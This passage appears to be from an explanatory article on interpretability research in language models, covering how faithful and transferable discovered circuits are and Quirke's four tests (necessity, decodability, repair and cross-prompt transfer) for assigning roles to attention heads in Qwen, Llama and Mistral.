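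But the circuits aren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached 71.7% on rarer words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain many of the other circuits' edges. Results from a second task, subject-verb agreement, support this explanation, because the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger there and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

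They also checked that their method can detect real specialisation by training small transformers on a task in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from memory". Direct ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the method found the difference. It would still miss differences between token positions, because it includes or excludes each edge at all positions at once, and Haklay and colleagues showed how much this can miss.

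Testing only a circuit's nodes, and not its edges, can also make it look far more complete than it is. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each node in a circuit, its accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the edges that ACDC had selected.

How much accuracy a circuit recovers also depends on the search method. A gradient method that had the best average results in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark recovered 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC at the same circuit sizes. The gradient method ranks each edge independently, so it can select edges that don't connect into a working route.

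Between 85% and 100% of the copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads, appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. The edges found in only one condition came disproportionately from heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely. A list of heads found in repeated searches is therefore a better standard for a head score than the result of a single search. A head missing from one published circuit may still belong to another valid one.

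### Four tests of a head's role

A faithful circuit shows which components are enough to reproduce a behaviour, but not what each of them computes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a single-author preprint, separates four kinds of evidence that researchers use to assign a role to a head:

1. **Necessity.** Set the head's output to zero and check whether the model does worse on the task, and more so than on other tasks.
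2. **Decodability.** Check whether a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task the prompt sets.
3. **Same-prompt repair.** Ablate the head, then restore its original output at some token positions and measure how much of the damage disappears.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Take the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation, insert it into a similar prompt that asks for another, and check whether the answer changes to fit the first operation.

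The third test doesn't show what information the head supplies. Restoring the head's output at every position would undo the ablation completely, whatever the head does. Restoring it only at the prompt's tokens, or only at the answer's, shows when the model depends on the head.

Of the four tests, only transfer tests whether the head carries an operation that can be used elsewhere. It needs controls because inserting any output from another prompt can change the answer. One control takes the output from a prompt with the target prompt's operation but different details. Another takes it from a prompt with a different operation but the same answer. The transfer counts only if it has a larger effect than these controls and changes which answer the model ranks first.

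Quirke applied the tests to heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

### A head for time arithmetic in Qwen

The clock-time prompts ask what time it is a certain number of hours before or after a given time. Quirke selected five heads in Qwen for this task. Ablating all five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which made the answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop on any other type of prompt was 0.486 nats.

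Head 0.0, in the first layer, was the most important of the five. Restoring its original output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. So the model needs head 0.0 when it processes the question. Quirke also found that a classifier could identify the type of task from the combined outputs of the selected heads. These results suggest, but don't establish, that head 0.0 carries information about whether to add or subtract.

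Quirke then inserted the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as likely. Without a control, this increase would look like a successful transfer of addition.

But the effect was at least as large when the head's output came from another subtraction prompt, where there was no difference in operation to transfer. The log-probability of that prompt's answer rose by 1.338. Answers that fitted the original prompt, answers that fitted the operation and nonsensical answers all became more likely. The head's output seems to carry general information about the prompt it came from, not an instruction to add.

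Other heads gave similar results. A repair of 1 means restoring the head at the prompt's tokens undid all the damage, and values slightly above 1 mean the answer became a little more likely than in the intact model.

| Model and task | Head | Repair at the prompt's tokens | Result of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 for the control |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
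| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 0.95 | Similar to the controls |

The failure is unsurprising for one of these heads, 8.1. A classifier could identify the type of task with 91% accuracy from the combined outputs of Mistral's five comparison heads. From head 8.1 alone, it could identify the particular comparison, such as largest or smallest, only 4% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the five kinds. The head passed Quirke's decodability test, but there was no sign that it carried the information the transfer was supposed to move.

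The necessity test can also provide evidence against a head's supposed role. Head 23.12 in Qwen had the largest selective effect on arithmetic and was necessary at the answer's tokens. But in a larger set of prompts, ablating the five arithmetic heads, of which 23.12 was by far the most important, reduced the share of exactly correct answers by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by 10 points on other prompts, mostly clock times. It would therefore be a mistake to call 23.12 an arithmetic head.

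### What the failed transfers leave open

The full set of transfer controls covers only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations. Each task had 25 prompts with fixed templates, and Quirke doesn't give confidence intervals for most of the head results. The first test also used zero-ablation, which can harm the model in ways unrelated to the information a head carries.

A more basic difficulty is that the transfer has to override the target prompt. When a researcher replaces one head's output, the prompt still contains "subtract" and all the other heads still have access to it. A head might carry the operation and still have its effect outweighed by the other heads.

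To test whether the method can detect a transferable state, Quirke used a function vector, a direction in the residual stream that represents a task and is computed by averaging over prompts that contain examples of it. Quirke credits Todd and colleagues with showing that such vectors can carry a task into a new prompt. In Qwen, adding a function vector for a comparison task to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. The method can therefore detect some internal states that carry a task between prompts.

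But the same vector left the success rate at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. This case is closer to the head experiments. The positive result shows that the method works when the prompt allows the task, but doesn't show that it would work against a competing instruction.

A second control used a small transformer that Quirke trained to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. The model developed a compact internal state for the operation in only one of three training runs, so the other two couldn't test the method. In that run, changing the state raised the rate of answers that fitted the other operation from 4% to 94%, while the strongest random change of the same size raised it to 33%. Changing an internal state can therefore override an explicit instruction, but this state was in the residual stream, not in a single head's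 output.

Quirke also tried longer calculations in Qwen, such as adding or subtracting two numbers and multiplying the result by a third. A classifier could easily tell from the residual stream whether the first step was addition or subtraction. Adding the corresponding direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, so the true success rate is probably below 11%. This rules out a large effect for that direction in that layer, but other layers or groups of heads could still carry the operation.

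### Different scores pick different heads

An induction score measures where a head attends, while a function-vector score measures whether its output helps carry a task into another prompt. Heads that score high on either measure could help a model learn a task from examples, since the model might copy from an earlier example or work out what the examples have in common.

Quirke cites two studies in which the choice of score changed the result. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, distinguish induction heads from function-vector heads. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that the heads with a causal effect on a task largely differed from those that represent a concept the same way across prompts.

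A researcher who ranks heads by only one of these scores could therefore find a group of heads that matters and still describe the wrong mechanism. Ablating the top heads might not reveal the mistake, because both groups may be necessary. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher would need prompts on which they predict different answers. For example, a prompt might pair words with their opposites and end with a new word. An induction head would have no earlier copy of that word to match, but a function-vector head could still help by supplying the task.
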